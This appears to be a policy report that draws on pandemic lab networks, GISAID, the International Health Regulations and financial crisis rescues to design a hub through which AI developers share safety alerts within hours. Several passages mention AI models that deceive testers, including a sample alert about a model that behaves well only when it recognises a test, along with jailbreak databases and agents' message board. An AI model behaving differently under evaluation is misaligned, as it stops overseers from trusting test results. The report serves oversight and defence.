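During an outbreak, competing laboratories can share unfinished findings within hours if they already know each other and trust that they will get credit. Governments share less readily, because a country that reports a new disease may lose trade and tourism and get little in return. AI developers face similar problems, but their findings are harder to check and may help a competitor.

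### A month to identify SARS

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) appeared in southern China in November 2002. On 17 March 2003, after a weekend of phone calls, the World Health Organization (WHO) recruited 11 laboratories in nine countries to find the cause (WHO, 2003). Every laboratory it asked agreed to join, and two more, in Beijing and Guangdong, joined in early April.

These laboratories normally competed to publish first, but now they held a daily conference call and posted microscope pictures, genetic sequences and test protocols on a secure website. Members could use what they received only for the joint project, and they needed a laboratory's permission to show its results to outsiders. WHO credited the discovery to all 13 laboratories jointly in *Coronavirus never before seen in humans is the cause of SARS* (2003).

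The first leads were wrong. On 18 March, laboratories in Germany reported what looked like a paramyxovirus, from the family that includes measles, and one in Hong Kong had uncertain signs of human metapneumovirus, which belongs to the same family. The Rotterdam laboratory that had discovered metapneumovirus sent a car to Frankfurt overnight to collect samples, and by 21 March it had found no metapneumovirus in them. The same day, the University of Hong Kong reported growing an unknown virus from two patients. The American laboratory identified a coronavirus two days later.

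Laboratories kept finding metapneumovirus in other patients, so the Rotterdam team infected monkeys with metapneumovirus, the coronavirus, or both. The coronavirus alone caused the full disease. WHO announced this on 16 April, 30 days after the network began. The network had a strong lead after six days and proof 24 days later. If the laboratories had waited for proof before sharing anything, they would have lost most of a month. A wrong lead did little harm, because the other laboratories could test it within days.

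WHO could set up the SARS network in a weekend because it had coordinated influenza laboratories since 1952. By 2003 there were 112 national influenza centres in 83 countries. The National Academies' *Learning from SARS* (2004) recounts that WHO activated them on 19 February because of bird flu cases in a Hong Kong family. These laboratories tested samples from a patient with severe pneumonia in Hanoi and ruled out influenza, according to *Global Surveillance, National Surveillance, and SARS*. Some, including those in Rotterdam and Paris, then joined the SARS network.

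Good connections between laboratories could not get a government to report an outbreak sooner. *Progress in Global Surveillance and Response Capacity* describes a three-month delay before WHO heard about SARS in southern China. Even after the virus was identified, the first tests missed many early infections, and health workers contained the outbreak largely by isolating patients and tracing their contacts.

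### A database with conditions

Influenza researchers had another reason to withhold data. Anyone can download a virus's genetic sequence anonymously from an open database such as GenBank, which the US government runs, so a better-equipped team could publish an analysis before the scientist who posted the sequence. Some scientists waited until their own papers were out. Governments worried about being blamed for a pandemic or losing any rights they had in the data.

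One early solution was a password-protected section of a database at Los Alamos in the United States, open to a limited group working on H5 bird flu. In 2006 the Italian scientist Ilaria Capua refused an offer to join it and put her sequence from Nigeria in GenBank instead. That August, more than 70 scientists signed a letter in *Nature* proposing a new system. *Data, disease and diplomacy* (Elbe and Buckland-Merrett, 2017) traces how the proposal became the Global Initiative on Sharing All Influenza Data (GISAID), which opened in May 2008. The 21 months in between were spent largely on legal terms, governance and building the database.

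Anyone who proves their identity and accepts the terms can use GISAID. Users must credit the people who supplied the data and try to collaborate with them, and they may not pass the data to anyone who hasn't registered. Contributors keep any rights they have. Users may develop vaccines and other products from the data, but they may not restrict others' use of it.

These terms helped persuade scientists to share before publication, and GISAID became the main source of coronavirus genomes during COVID-19. *Critics decry access, transparency issues with key trove of coronavirus sequences* (Wadman, 2021) reports that it held more than 700,000 genomes from over 160 countries by March 2021. *Efficient compression of SARS-CoV-2 genome data using Nucleotide Archival Format* reports that it later had about twice as many as the open databases. But some scientists may have chosen GISAID because so many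 others already used it, so its size doesn't prove that the terms caused the sharing.

The terms also make research harder to check. McLaughlin and colleagues (2025) could share the sequences behind *Phylogeographic evaluation of the effectiveness of Canadian travel restrictions* only with other authorised users.

GISAID's control over access has caused more serious disputes. Awesome Capital's *Control issues* (2023), a repost of an investigation by the journal *Science*, reports that several virologists lost their data streams without explanation, apparently after mildly criticizing GISAID. GISAID also suspended researchers who wrote a report on the origins of COVID-19. It told Science Chronicle (2025) that it had warned them that publishing would break their agreement.

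In October 2025 GISAID stopped updating data feeds for several public tools that tracked new variants. One was Nextstrain, which shows how viruses are related and spreading. In *Facts surrounding data-related complaints, 20 January 2026* (2026), GISAID accused one user of sharing login details and said another user's dashboard let people anonymously download details of more than 17 million viruses.

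If true, these would be clear violations. GISAID's case against Nextstrain was weaker. It said few people were still downloading certain data packages Nextstrain prepared, but Bedford and Neher (2026) reply in *Joint response to GISAID regarding termination of SARS-CoV-2 data feeds* that the packages were only a by-product of the feed.

Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, partly because the one appeal GISAID mentions went to its own compliance board. Nextstrain still publishes analyses based on open data, but fewer people can now watch for new variants in GISAID's larger collection. Think Global Health's *To Finish the Pandemic Agreement, WHO Needs a Trustworthy Viral Database* warns that a similar interruption early in the next pandemic would be devastating.

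An AI network that limited access to registered members would give its operator the same power. Members could reduce the danger by keeping copies of important warnings and sending appeals to someone outside the organisation.

### Fourteen days in January

In the first days of the COVID-19 pandemic, scientists sequenced the virus much faster than they could publish the results. The table combines the Associated Press's 2020 investigation, documents that a US congressional committee released in 2024, and the scientists' accounts.

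| Date | Sequencing | Sharing and publication |
|---|---|---|
| 27 December 2019 | Vision Medicals, a company in Guangzhou, has most of the genome | None in public |
| 28 December | Lili Ren's team in Beijing has a nearly complete genome | Ren submits it to GenBank, which doesn't publish it |
| 31 December | | Wuhan announces a group of pneumonia cases |
| 2 January 2020 | The Wuhan Institute of Virology finishes a genome | None in public |
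| 3 January | China's Center for Disease Control finishes one | Health officials bar laboratories from publishing without permission |
| 5 January | Zhang Yongzhen's team in Shanghai finishes one | Zhang warns the health authorities |
| 9 January | | China announces a new coronavirus, but no genome |
| 11 January | | Edward Holmes, an Australian-based colleague, posts Zhang's genome online |
| 12 January | | China shares genomes with WHO; officials order Zhang's laboratory to close for "rectification" |

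GISAID maintains that it published the first genome on 10 January. *Science* found that much of the evidence contradicts this. Either way, at least four laboratories had a complete or nearly complete genome by 5 January, almost a week before any was public.

The GenBank submission could have made the genome public two weeks earlier. GenBank's staff asked for missing technical details, received no reply, and eventually removed the entry from their queue. They had no reason to know it was urgent. As with OpenAI's message board, nobody connected the person who had the important information with the person who had the authority to act.

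The delay held up work on tests and vaccines. The American company Moderna and US government scientists chose the sequence for their vaccine on 13 January, two days after Holmes's post, and gave the first volunteer a dose on 16 March. If the genome had come out on 2 January and every later step had taken the same time, that dose would have come nine days earlier. An approved vaccine might not have reached people nine days earlier, because later trials also depended on factories, regulators and how many volunteers caught the virus.

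A laboratory in Berlin lost less time in developing a test because it had already designed several candidates from related viruses and used the genome to choose among them. WHO published the laboratory's first protocol on 13 January. Scientists in Thailand had found a coronavirus in a traveller from Wuhan but needed the published genome to confirm that it was the new one. They reported the first known case outside China, also on 13 January.

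Other researchers began using the data almost immediately. Nextstrain (2025) started updating its public tracker from GISAID's sequences on 19 January, eight days after Holmes's post. The SARS laboratories had shared every useful result as it appeared, without waiting for government approval. In 2020, scientists had better equipment but needed permission from officials who feared the consequences.

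### Two countries that lost by sharing

Indonesia stopped sending virus samples to WHO's network on 20 December 2006, when it had more human cases of H5N1 bird flu than any other country. Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, objected that companies had used samples from affected countries to develop vaccines without consulting those countries. The countries then could not afford the vaccines. Indonesia's refusal became an international dispute in early 2007.

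WHO counted 42 human cases of the virus and 37 deaths in Indonesia during 2007. Sharing samples would not have cured these patients, but the refusal was dangerous because the virus could have begun to spread easily between people while foreign laboratories were unable to study it. That didn't happen, so nobody knows how much the missing samples would have mattered.

WHO's members answered Indonesia's complaint with the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011. It treats sharing viruses and sharing the resulting benefits as equally important. A vaccine company that receives samples must sign a contract with WHO and choose from a list of commitments, such as donating some of its pandemic vaccine or selling some at affordable prices. Companies that use the network also pay half of its running costs. The agreement took more than four years to negotiate. It covers only influenza viruses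 that could cause a pandemic and doesn't clearly cover genetic sequences, so a company that can make a vaccine from a downloaded sequence may need neither a sample nor a contract.

In November 2021, by contrast, southern African scientists shared their findings quickly and their countries suffered for it. Laboratories in Botswana and South Africa noticed an unusual coronavirus variant, and South Africa reported it to WHO on 24 November. The next day, Britain announced a ban on flights from six southern African countries. On 26 November, WHO named the variant Omicron and the United States announced restrictions on eight countries.

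Omicron was already in Europe when South Africa reported it. Dutch officials later found the variant in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, before the report. The travel bans may have delayed some infections, but they could not keep the variant out.

In an industry survey, South African tourism businesses estimated that they lost nearly 1 billion rand (about $60 million) in cancelled bookings within two days of the British ban. Travellers' fear of the variant also contributed to the cancellations, so the bans may not explain the whole loss. Fewer flights also threatened supplies of the chemicals that South African laboratories needed to sequence more samples. Britain removed the countries from its list on 15 December, and the United States lifted its restrictions at the end of the month.

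A health official in another country could reasonably conclude that it was safer to let a neighbouring country report first. AI companies may draw a similar conclusion from the European Commission's reported plans to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic.

### A legal duty to warn

WHO's members rewrote the International Health Regulations in 2005 because of SARS. The new version covers any event that could spread disease internationally, rather than a few named diseases. Each country must keep a contact point that WHO can reach at all times. Countries must also notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing that an event may be a public health emergency of international concern.

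The reporting deadline runs from when the country finishes its assessment, so a slow assessment delays the notice. The UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol* also requires the health department to approve the notice. A reporting law for AI would have the same weakness if a developer could spend weeks deciding whether an event was an "incident".

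WHO can ask a country to confirm accounts of an outbreak from journalists, doctors or other governments without waiting for the country to report it. The country then has 24 hours to reply. On 1 January 2020 WHO asked China about the cases in Wuhan, and China replied two days later. Such delays are common. WHO's regional office for the Americas reports that 66% of replies in 2022 came within 24 to 48 hours (PAHO, 2023).

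WHO usually keeps a country's notice confidential among officials at first, but it can pass on what other governments need to protect people. If a country refuses help with a serious danger, WHO can also share what it knows with others. This gives the country some privacy without letting it block a warning indefinitely.

The Regulations also limit how other countries may react. According to Resolve to Save Lives' *IHR Key Obligations and Rights for States Parties* (2026), a country that significantly disrupts international travel must tell WHO within 48 hours and give its reasons and scientific evidence. It must not restrict travel more than it needs to. But WHO can't fine a country or lift a travel ban, and the Regulations don't compensate a country that loses money because it gave an honest warning.

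Amendments to the Regulations, in force since 19 September 2025, created a higher level of alert called a "pandemic emergency" and required each country to have an authority that coordinates its work under the Regulations. They also set up a committee to help countries carry them out, but gave it no power to punish. Eleven countries, including the United States, Germany and Canada, rejected the amendments, seven of them because their parliaments had to approve the changes first.

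WHO's members adopted a separate Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. It can't take effect until they finish an annex on how countries will share dangerous pathogens and the vaccines, treatments and other benefits that result. The dispute is the same as Indonesia's earlier one, but it now also covers other diseases and genetic data. In May 2026 the members gave themselves another year to finish the annex (Buder, 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*).

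The African countries want whichever country or region supplies pathogens and data to keep control of them, and they want manufacturers to sign binding contracts before getting access. The European Union would build on existing laboratories and databases, with different rules for different kinds of access. The EU and other industrialised countries warn that requiring full contracts for early research could slow it and encourage scientists to avoid the system. Pakistan, speaking for its region, argued that countries will share quickly when they can see what they get back, according to Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*.

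Both sides have a good point, because strict terms can discourage users and loose terms can discourage suppliers. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that member states still disagreed in September about the roles of laboratories and databases and about which pathogens to cover. After another round of talks in November, they still hoped to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*.

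### How AI findings differ

Countries compete for trade and tourists, but they don't sell competing products based on what they report to WHO. South Africa lost money because of how others reacted to its warning, not because another country used the information to take its customers. A developer that warns a rival about a valuable training method may lose in both ways, as in the earlier model of two developers.

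Credit would also be a weaker reward for AI developers. WHO could offer 13 laboratories a share in a famous discovery, which can make a scientist's career. A developer's researchers might value similar recognition, but the managers who approve warnings may care more about the next product.

Outsiders can also check for a virus more easily than for a fault in an AI model. Several SARS laboratories tested samples from the same patients, and Thailand found the COVID-19 virus in a traveller it tested. Even if a country hides an outbreak, infected people may carry the virus across its borders, where other countries can detect it. A fault in an unreleased model can stay hidden inside one company for months unless an embedded evaluator tests the model independently.

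Finally, a genome comes in a standard form. The coronavirus genome is a string of nearly 30,000 letters, and a computer can compare two such strings in seconds. Scientists can usually agree on whether a mutation is present, even if they disagree about what it does. A finding that an AI model deceives its testers is harder to compare, because it depends on the prompts, the tools, the version of the model and what the testers count as deception. Two developers could run the same test on their own models and correctly report different results.

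Jailbreaks are much closer to genomes, so a shared database of them could use terms like GISAID's, with registered users, credit for the finder and limits on passing the data on. The largest developers might supply most of the entries, but outside researchers and small companies would find some too. These smaller contributors would be in a position like Indonesia's if the large developers used their jailbreaks to build better safeguards and kept the safeguards to themselves.

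## What do regulator–industry networks in financial crises teach?

A regulator that already knows the main firms can bring competitors together and help them reach an agreement within days, as the Federal Reserve Bank of New York did for a failing hedge fund in 1998. It hosted the same kind of meeting for the investment bank Lehman Brothers in 2008, but Lehman went bankrupt. Although many of the participants knew each other well both times, the proposed 2008 rescue was much larger and needed the consent of British regulators who weren't at the meeting.

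### What each bank could not see

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was a hedge fund, a lightly regulated investment fund for wealthy clients. From 1994, it looked for pairs of bonds whose prices had moved unusually far apart, bought the cheaper one, bet against the other, and profited if the gap closed. Each gap was small, so LTCM borrowed heavily to make larger bets. Its assets were worth about 28 times its own capital, according to *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit agency. A 3.6% fall in their value would have wiped out that capital.

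More than 75 banks and other firms lent to LTCM or traded with it. Each knew about its own trades and usually held collateral against them, but none knew the total size of the fund's positions. Bank examiners missed the danger too, because LTCM was not among any bank's largest exposures. The fund's partners included two Nobel laureates and a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, and many lenders trusted their reputations instead of demanding details. Some firms refused to deal with LTCM because they expected it to disclose too little.

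On 17 August 1998, Russia devalued the rouble and stopped paying some of its debts. Investors rushed into the safest bonds, and price gaps widened around the world at once. The New York Fed's president, McDonough (1998), told Congress that LTCM had lost 52% for the year by the end of August. A fund that starts with assets of 28 times its capital, loses 52% of that capital and sells nothing is left with assets of 57 times its remaining capital.

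If LTCM had defaulted, its trading partners could have seized the fund's collateral and sold it all at once. GAO reported estimates that the 17 most exposed firms would have lost a total of $3 billion to $5 billion, which they could have survived. McDonough was more worried that the rush to sell would shut some markets for a day or longer and make borrowing more expensive for ordinary businesses.

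### From a Sunday visit to a Wednesday deal

The New York Fed had no authority over hedge funds. It learned of LTCM's trouble in early September because its staff regularly talked to banks and because the fund's partners phoned. On Friday 18 September, after failing to find new investors, the partners invited officials to look at the fund's positions. A team from the New York Fed and the Treasury visited on Sunday and found that the positions were much larger than the market had thought. The officials relied on an oral presentation and did not examine the fund's books, according to GAO's *Responses to Questions Concerning Long-Term Capital Management and Related Events* (2000).

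On Tuesday morning the New York Fed invited Goldman Sachs, Merrill Lynch and J.P. Morgan, the firms it thought knew the most about LTCM. The Swiss bank UBS soon joined them. Two teams examined whether the banks could take over the fund's bond and share positions, and decided they couldn't. A third team drafted a plan for a joint investment, and 13 firms met to discuss it that evening. On Wednesday the firms paused for about two hours while LTCM considered a rival offer. After it lapsed, they negotiated for five hours.

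Fourteen firms agreed to invest about $3.6 billion for 90% of the fund. Eleven paid about $300 million each, and the other three paid between $100 million and $125 million. Bear Stearns and Crédit Agricole refused to join. Bear Stearns processed LTCM's trades and felt that this already exposed it to enough risk. The investors had their money back by the end of 1999.

The New York Fed hosted the meeting and told all the firms about the same danger at once. It could warn them because LTCM had described its main positions to officials, though not to most of its lenders. The New York Fed contributed no public money and made no promises, as Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, confirmed in testimony (Federal Reserve Board, 1998). According to McDonough, its staff took no part in negotiating the terms.

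The firms also had good reason to agree because a collapse might have cost each of them between $300 million and $500 million, while the $300 million they each invested might be returned. Each would have done even better if only the others had paid, but meeting in one room let each firm see the others commit. Developers can't remove the temptation to let others act as easily when they share safety warnings, because they find dangers at different times and one of them always has to go first.

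An invitation from the Fed is also hard to decline, although Bear Stearns did. GAO found no evidence of direct pressure, but at least 10 of the 14 firms had, or would soon have, applications for mergers or other business awaiting the Fed's approval.

### Fixing a shared problem between crises

In January 1999, 12 large banks formed the Counterparty Risk Management Policy Group to better judge the risk that firms they traded with would fail to repay them. The group recommended that banks tell regulators more about these trading relationships, but only voluntarily, informally and in confidence. The Frontier Model Forum's members later chose similar terms for sharing safety findings.

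In 2005 the Policy Group warned about credit derivatives, many of which work like insurance against a borrower's default. Dealers were trading them faster than their staff could check the paperwork. By September, the 14 largest dealers had more than 150,000 trades whose terms the two sides had not formally confirmed. An error could go unnoticed until a borrower defaulted and the two sides disagreed about who owed what.

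Customers made the backlog worse by transferring their side of a trade to someone else without asking the dealer. The dealer might find out 90 days later, when a payment arrived from an unexpected party. Any dealer that insisted on giving its consent first could lose customers to dealers that didn't. American bank supervisors had noticed the backlogs by late 2003 and were monitoring each bank's efforts to reduce its own, but no bank could end these transfers alone.

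The New York Fed then brought together the 14 dealers and their regulators from several countries. The dealers agreed to require consent, confirm more trades electronically and meet common targets. Some put their staff in a room with another firm's staff until they had matched nearly all the trades between the two firms. The table uses figures from GAO's *Credit Derivatives* (2007).

| | September 2005 | October 2006 |
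|---|---|---|
| All unconfirmed trades | 153,860 | 37,306 |
| Unconfirmed for more than 30 days | 97,650 | 5,558 |
| Share of monthly trades confirmed electronically | 46% | 85% |

Regulators followed this progress without seeing any single dealer's figures, because a data company called Markit combined the dealers' figures first. Combining figures would also let the FMF publish the typical delay in its members' warnings without revealing which company was slowest.

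The backlog had partly returned by March 2007, when 11,940 trades had been unconfirmed for more than 30 days, although by then four more dealers were reporting and monthly trading had grown by 82%. *Derivatives processing backlogs worsen* describes an industry survey in which the average backlog rose from 5.5 days' worth of business in 2006 to 6.6 in 2007.

The work still helped when Lehman failed. The dealers had promised to help build a central electronic record of credit derivatives. In October 2008 its operator, DTCC, used it to settle $72 billion of contracts that insured Lehman's debt, and firms had to pay each other only about $5.2 billion. But regulators also needed to know who had traded with Lehman itself, and the record was not designed to show that.

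### The Lehman weekend

Officials had six months to prepare for Lehman's failure. In March 2008 the Fed lent about $29 billion to help J.P. Morgan buy Bear Stearns, and most observers expected Lehman to be the next investment bank in trouble. The New York Fed placed two monitors inside Lehman and two inside each of its three large competitors. But Lehman had more than 900,000 derivative contracts, compared with about 20,000 transactions at LTCM, and in August officials still did not know how much it owed to whom on them.

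*September 2008*, a chapter in the final report of Congress's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC), describes what happened next. Patrick Parkinson, a Fed official, wanted to form a group of senior executives to plan for a large firm's default, as the Policy Group had recommended. He also wanted more information about Lehman's contracts. But a recent meeting with Lehman to collect such information had "caused a stir", and New York Fed officials feared that asking for copies of the contracts would signal that Lehman was in trouble. In early September Parkinson drafted a letter requesting the information, but Lehman failed before the letter or the group could help.

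If officials ask for information only in an emergency, the request reveals that there is one. Regular requests to every firm avoid this. Similarly, a call from one AI developer's safety team to another's will cause less alarm and fewer rumours if the two teams talk every week.

At 6:15 p.m. on Friday 12 September, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson told the heads of the large banks, gathered at the New York Fed, that there would be no bailout for Lehman, according to CNN Money's *Three days that shook the world* (2008). He wanted them to finance Lehman's least attractive assets so that another bank could buy the rest, and to plan for a bankruptcy on Monday in case this failed. On Saturday, Bank of America gave up on Lehman and agreed to buy Merrill Lynch instead, leaving the British bank Barclays as the only possible buyer.

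Accounts differ on whether the other banks reached an agreement. Baxter, the New York Fed's top lawyer, testified in *Too Big to Fail* (2010) that the banks had agreed by Sunday to finance about $30 billion of assets. In CNN Money's *A flag on the play*, one participant also recalled that the terms were ready that morning. But the FCIC concluded that the banks failed to agree on a rescue. Both accounts may be partly right, since Baxter acknowledged that the banks never settled the final structure.

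Barclays' purchase of Lehman collapsed over a guarantee. Lehman's trading partners would have left unless Barclays promised to cover Lehman's trades until the purchase was complete, which could take months. British rules required a shareholder vote before Barclays could promise this, and the authorities, who had their own reasons, would not waive it. According to the Taipei Times (2009), the Bank of England thought British banks were short of capital and Barclays was taking on too much. Channel 4's *How Britain could have saved Lehman Brothers* recounts that the chairman of the British regulator, Callum McCarthy, told the New York Fed's president, Timothy Geithner, that there was no British solution unless the United States explicitly guaranteed Lehman's trades.

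Baxter testified that the Americans learned only on Sunday that Barclays could not provide the guarantee. But a New York Fed planning paper of 10 September had listed shareholder approval and foreign regulators' consent among the issues to settle before the meeting. Since someone at the New York Fed had foreseen the problem, British officials with the power to decide should have joined the talks by Friday.

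Whether the Fed could lawfully have saved Lehman is still disputed. Baxter argued that it could not give Lehman an unlimited guarantee without enough collateral, but could lend the insurer AIG up to $85 billion two days later because AIG had sound businesses to pledge. Money and Banking's *Financial Crisis* (2018) quotes the Fed's chairman, Ben Bernanke, who said that saving Lehman would have meant breaking the law, and the economist Laurence Ball, who concluded that Lehman had ample collateral for a loan. They disagree partly because Ball was considering a loan and Baxter an unlimited guarantee. Politics also mattered. On 9 September, Paulson's chief of staff wrote that he couldn't "stomach" a bailout.

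Lehman filed for bankruptcy at 1:45 on Monday morning. The New York Fed kept making overnight loans to Lehman's American trading business so it could wind down its positions. Lehman's British trading business entered insolvency proceedings immediately, which froze its clients' positions.

### Did relationships make the difference?

People sometimes say that relationships saved LTCM and failed Lehman. The table gives some other explanations.

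| | LTCM, 1998 | Lehman, 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Total assets | About $125 billion | About $600 billion |
| Needed from other firms | $3.6 billion | About $30 billion, plus a buyer and its guarantee |
| Own capital left | About $0.4 billion | $28 billion reported, but the banks doubted it |
| What the other firms would get | 90% of the fund | Repayment from assets the buyer didn't want |
| State of the other firms | Solvent | Several close to failure |
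| Latest precedent | No recent rescue like it | A public loan for Bear Stearns |
| Consent needed from outside | LTCM's partners | British regulators and Barclays's shareholders |

Any of the factors in the middle four rows could have made the banks less willing to help in 2008. Bernanke told the FCIC that 12 of the 13 most important American financial institutions were at risk of failing within a week or two, so a bank that helped Lehman might soon need the money itself. The banks may also have hoped that the government would pay again, which is presumably why Paulson began by ruling it out.

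If Baxter is right, however, the banks overcame these obstacles and offered the money. Their relationships with each other and the New York Fed would then have worked in 2008 too, while the contact between New York and London failed. On the FCIC's account, size, fear and weak incentives may have been enough to stop the deal even if London had agreed.

It is also unclear how much harm the 1998 rescue prevented. Greenspan guessed that the chance of severe market disruption was well below 50%, and the economist Kevin Dowd thought LTCM would not have failed even without the Fed, according to *Some Lessons on the Rescue of Long-Term Capital Management* (Haubrich, 2007). *The costs and benefits of moral suasion* (Furfine, 2001) examined overnight loans between banks and found that lenders had not cut off the nine commercial banks that later joined the rescue. Those banks borrowed less by choice,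 so the market does not seem to have expected any of them to fail.

We can't tell from these two crises how much relationships mattered, because the crises differed in too many other ways. But relationships seem to have saved time in 1998. Officials saw LTCM's positions on a Sunday, and by Wednesday evening 14 competitors had agreed on a rescue. That seems unlikely to have happened if the New York Fed had first needed to find out whom to call.

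### The costs of closeness

People close to a rescue get commercially valuable information. In 1998 Goldman Sachs helped plan the joint investment in LTCM while also taking part in the rival offer led by Warren Buffett's company. No other firm in the core group had a stake in both plans, though that doesn't prove Goldman misused what it knew. Ten years later, Lehman's bankruptcy estate alleged that J.P. Morgan had promised to send a team to consider an investment but instead sent senior risk managers to examine Lehman's confidential plans. J.P. Morgan was also demanding more collateral from Lehman, which J.P. Morgan said it needed because its own exposure was growing.

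Confidential information can leak through friendships too. In 2015 Goldman paid New York State's financial regulator $50 million after one of its employees, who had recently left the New York Fed, obtained confidential supervisory documents from a former colleague there.

Investors seem to think connections to officials are valuable. The economist Daron Acemoglu and colleagues studied share prices in November 2008, when news came out that Geithner would be nominated as Treasury secretary. Shares in financial firms with ties to him had gained about 6% more than expected by the end of the first full day of trading. The economists suggested that officials in a crisis rely on advice from a small circle of people they already know. Investors may have expected those people's firms to do better, even if nobody intended to favour them.

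Regulators can also come to see problems the way the industry does, which economists call capture. A 2009 review that the New York Fed commissioned from David Beim, a finance professor, found that the Fed's supervisors often deferred too much to the banks. The same could happen to METR's staff at Anthropic, to government testers who need developers' cooperation, and to the developers' planned FINRA-style standards body.

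Rescues can create moral hazard, meaning that people take more risks because they expect others to bear the losses. Furfine found that large, complex American banks paid about 0.04 percentage points less for overnight loans after the LTCM rescue, or roughly $420,000 a year on $1 billion. Lenders may have decided that the Fed would protect such banks, or they may have concluded that the banks were well run, since most had not lent to LTCM. McDonough himself accepted that the rescue had increased moral hazard but thought it was justified. The economist Cowen, in *Bailout of Long-Term Capital ... A Bad Precedent?*, argued that the rescue had made the 2008 crisis worse by protecting LTCM's creditors.

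An AI safety network should create less moral hazard than this if it only passes on warnings, because a developer that receives a warning still has to pay for its own repairs and bear its own losses.

### Standing groups and the failures of 2023

After 2008, governments tried to avoid another last-minute clash like the one over Barclays. In 2011 the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, called for a crisis management group for each of the world's most important banks. In each group, regulators from the bank's home country and the main countries where it operates meet regularly, exchange information, and agree in advance how they would deal with its failure.

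In March 2023, one of these banks, Credit Suisse, was close to collapse. Its group, which included Swiss, American and British authorities, had been preparing for months and had a workable plan to make investors bear the losses while the bank kept operating. The Swiss authorities instead arranged a sale to its rival UBS over a weekend, with public financial support, partly because they feared how markets would react to the plan. A Financial Stability Board review that October found that the preparation had helped the authorities work together, but that they needed to communicate better with countries outside the core group. The group's preparation gave the Swiss a second option, which American officials had lacked on the Sunday of the Lehman weekend.

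Silicon Valley Bank had no such group because it was not important enough internationally. Its customers withdrew $42 billion on Thursday 9 March 2023 and asked for about $100 billion more the next day. Regulators closed it on Friday morning, before they could use a weekend to find a buyer. During 2022 the bank had not tested its ability to borrow from the Fed, and when the run came it could not move enough collateral to the Fed in time. Its supervisors already knew about many of its weaknesses. The Fed's own review counted 31 unresolved findings, about three times as many as at similar banks, and concluded that supervisors had not acted forcefully enough.

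A week after the withdrawals began, 11 large banks jointly deposited $30 billion in another struggling bank, First Republic. This was the closest thing in 2023 to the LTCM rescue, and the banks arranged it with the government's encouragement. But the deposits did not restore customers' confidence in First Republic or reverse the fall in value of its long-term loans. The bank failed on 1 May, 46 days after the deposits, and regulators sold it to JPMorgan.

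Silicon Valley Bank was only the 16th-largest bank in the United States, but its failure led the government to guarantee all its deposits to prevent runs on other banks. The authorities had reserved their most careful cross-border preparations for much larger banks. An AI network that included only the FMF's six members could likewise be unprepared for a dangerous model from a smaller developer.

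## How could a network be built to work within hours?

A network could deliver an alert within hours if every developer signed one agreement with an independent hub, gave a named employee authority to send warnings, and let findings go out before an evaluator had finished checking them. Most of these measures have precedents, but nobody has tried combining them in a network of frontier developers.

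### Pairs, an industry hub or a government hub?

Developers could warn each other directly, through a hub run by the industry, or through a government agency.

| | Direct pairs | Industry hub | Government hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fastest between two companies that know each other, slow when many need the warning | One message reaches everyone, after a short check | Can be fast, but depends on budgets, clearances and politics |
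| Trust | Rests on a few people, and ends if they leave or the companies fall out | Members control who sees what, but outsiders can't check it | Companies fear that a warning will reach someone who can punish them |
| Legal protection | Separate terms for each pair; private calls can look like collusion | One agreement that lawyers have reviewed, but no immunity | Congress could add immunity, and officials can pass on intelligence |
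| Capture | Favours the best-connected companies | The largest members may write the rules | Officials may defer to the companies or favour some of them |

The simplest argument for a hub is that it requires fewer contracts. Without one, *n* companies need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 contracts for each to have an agreement with every other, which is 15 for six companies and 66 for twelve. With a hub, each company signs one contract, so the totals are six and twelve. A thirteenth company would sign one contract with the hub instead of negotiating with twelve other companies. The FMF's members already have this advantage because they signed a common agreement.

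A government hub could give companies information they can't get from each other. Banerjee and Aarne want the Department of Homeland Security to run one that would send developers profiles of attackers, details of undisclosed software flaws, and live alerts about operations against AI companies. But the department's planned AI-ISAC was still a draft memo seven months after the White House asked for it. Developers also have reason to be wary of sharing information with a government that took two of Anthropic's models offline after hearing about a jailbreak.

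An independent nonprofit hub seems the best choice, with government agencies connected to it but not in charge. NASA's aviation system shows that a government body can win people's trust if it has no power to punish them, but CAISI belongs to a department that can restrict developers' sales. The FMF could host the hub soonest. The hub would need a governing board on which the FMF's six members don't hold a majority, and its agreement should let members phone each other directly about a live attack.

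### An alert, hour by hour

Suppose a developer makes the Friday finding at 3 p.m. The times in the table are suggestions.

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| Friday, 3 p.m. | Researchers tell their company's duty officer |
| 4 p.m. | The duty officer sends a one-page alert to the hub |
| 4:30 p.m. | The hub checks who sent it and forwards it to the other duty officers |
| 5:30 p.m. | Deadline for acknowledging the alert |
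| Saturday, 4:30 p.m. | Each recipient has answered "affected", "not affected" or "still checking" |
| From Saturday | An evaluator tries to reproduce the result |
| Within 30 days | The hub publishes the lesson, unless that would help attackers |

The rival hears of the problem 90 minutes after the researchers raise it. In the original example, this took six days even with prior agreements.

Each company has a **duty officer** on call at all hours, with a deputy, as WHO's member countries do for outbreaks. The officer should be an engineer or security specialist. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, applies a similar rule in its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), through which it works with companies. According to its *JCDC FAQs*, participants should hold operational roles and know about subjects such as threat analysis, and policy questions belong elsewhere. The Frontier Model Forum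 warns that information may not reach those who need it if nobody has the job of receiving it.

**Authority to send.** The chief executive would sign a standing order letting the duty officer send any type of finding that lawyers have already cleared, without asking the board. For other types, a named lawyer and a named executive would have four hours to object. If neither answered, the duty officer could send a notice listing only who should check what. OpenAI's on-call staff found its agents' message board in June but had no clear rules about whom to tell or who could stop the test.

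**The form.** The alert has five fields. For the Friday finding, they might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What was seen | One model behaves well only when it recognises a test. The change appeared after a particular stage of training |
| Confidence | 30% that the training method is the cause |
| Who is exposed | Probably any developer that uses the method |
| Requested action | Let the evaluator run the attached test on your newest model |
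| Handling label | Amber+Strict, from the Traffic Light Protocol that banks use |

For antitrust reasons, the form should never ask a recipient to promise a delay. The sender and recipients stop deleting records that investigators might need, since some companies keep prompts for only 30 days.

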